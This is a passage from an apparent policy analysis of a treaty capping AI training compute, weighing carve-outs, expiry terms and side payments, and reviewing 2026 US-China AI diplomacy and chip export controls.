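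A state might join more readily if the treaty guaranteed it a carve-out that no later vote could remove, for example for supervised medical models. This would reduce the state's losses without changing anyone's vote. The Montreal Protocol similarly let production exceed the 50 percent limit by up to 15 percent of the 1986 level, partly to supply developing countries. But the compute limit for a guaranteed carve-out should fall on its own schedule. A limit fixed at 10^25 FLOP would start at ten times a ceiling of 10^24 and would be about 2,400 times the ceiling after five years. The state with the exemption could then train almost anything it described as medical, while the ceiling still applied to everyone else's runs.

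An expiry date makes the restriction on loosening the ceiling temporary. If every member must agree to a renewal, a state with only nine of the ten votes needed to loosen the ceiling can wait for the treaty to end. It can also demand a looser ceiling in exchange for agreeing to renew, and its bargaining position improves as the date approaches. Finke warns that developers would use the last months to prepare for larger runs and that interest groups would know when to lobby. Drafters could weaken these incentives by making his two-year extension automatic, so that one government could not end the ceiling by refusing to negotiate. In practice, governments would then have to accept a seven-year term.

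Of these devices, payments are the safest for the lock because they don't change the voting rule. They could take the form of money, chips for running existing models, or cheap access to those models. A state that left would lose them, so they also give members a reason to stay. But if payments stopped when the ceiling rose, recipients might vote to keep it low, and six of them would be enough to block a loosening. The treaty should therefore promise payments for a fixed number of years, whatever happens to the ceiling. Payments would do little to persuade the United States and China, which would more likely pay than receive them.

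### What Washington and Beijing accept now

Neither government has offered to limit its developers' training compute. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes it as telling companies to press ahead, sound optimistic and police themselves.

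The United States and China have agreed to hold talks on AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House promised a first meeting by November. In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

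Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Xi's own position is that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to the state news agency Xinhua, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

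These commitments are shallow in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's sense, because they require little beyond what either government would do anyway. No outside body can make them stricter, and either government could leave with almost no consequences. They show that both sides see some shared danger, but not that either would let other states vote on what its companies may train.

Trump has ruled that out fairly clearly. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, he told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" (Hürriyet Daily News, *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*, 2026). Afterwards he was a little more open, saying that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not rules that would destroy trillions of dollars of value (Frudd, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, 2026). A schedule that only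 the two governments could change together would be closer to these statements than a fifteen-member review, but still far from them.

American export controls also reduce what Washington would gain from a treaty. On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent as saying that China is probably "many years behind" in making its own. As long as Washington believes this, it will expect the controls to hold China back somewhat without limiting American developers. It could offer to relax the controls in return for China's signature, but China would then have more chips to train with if the treaty failed.
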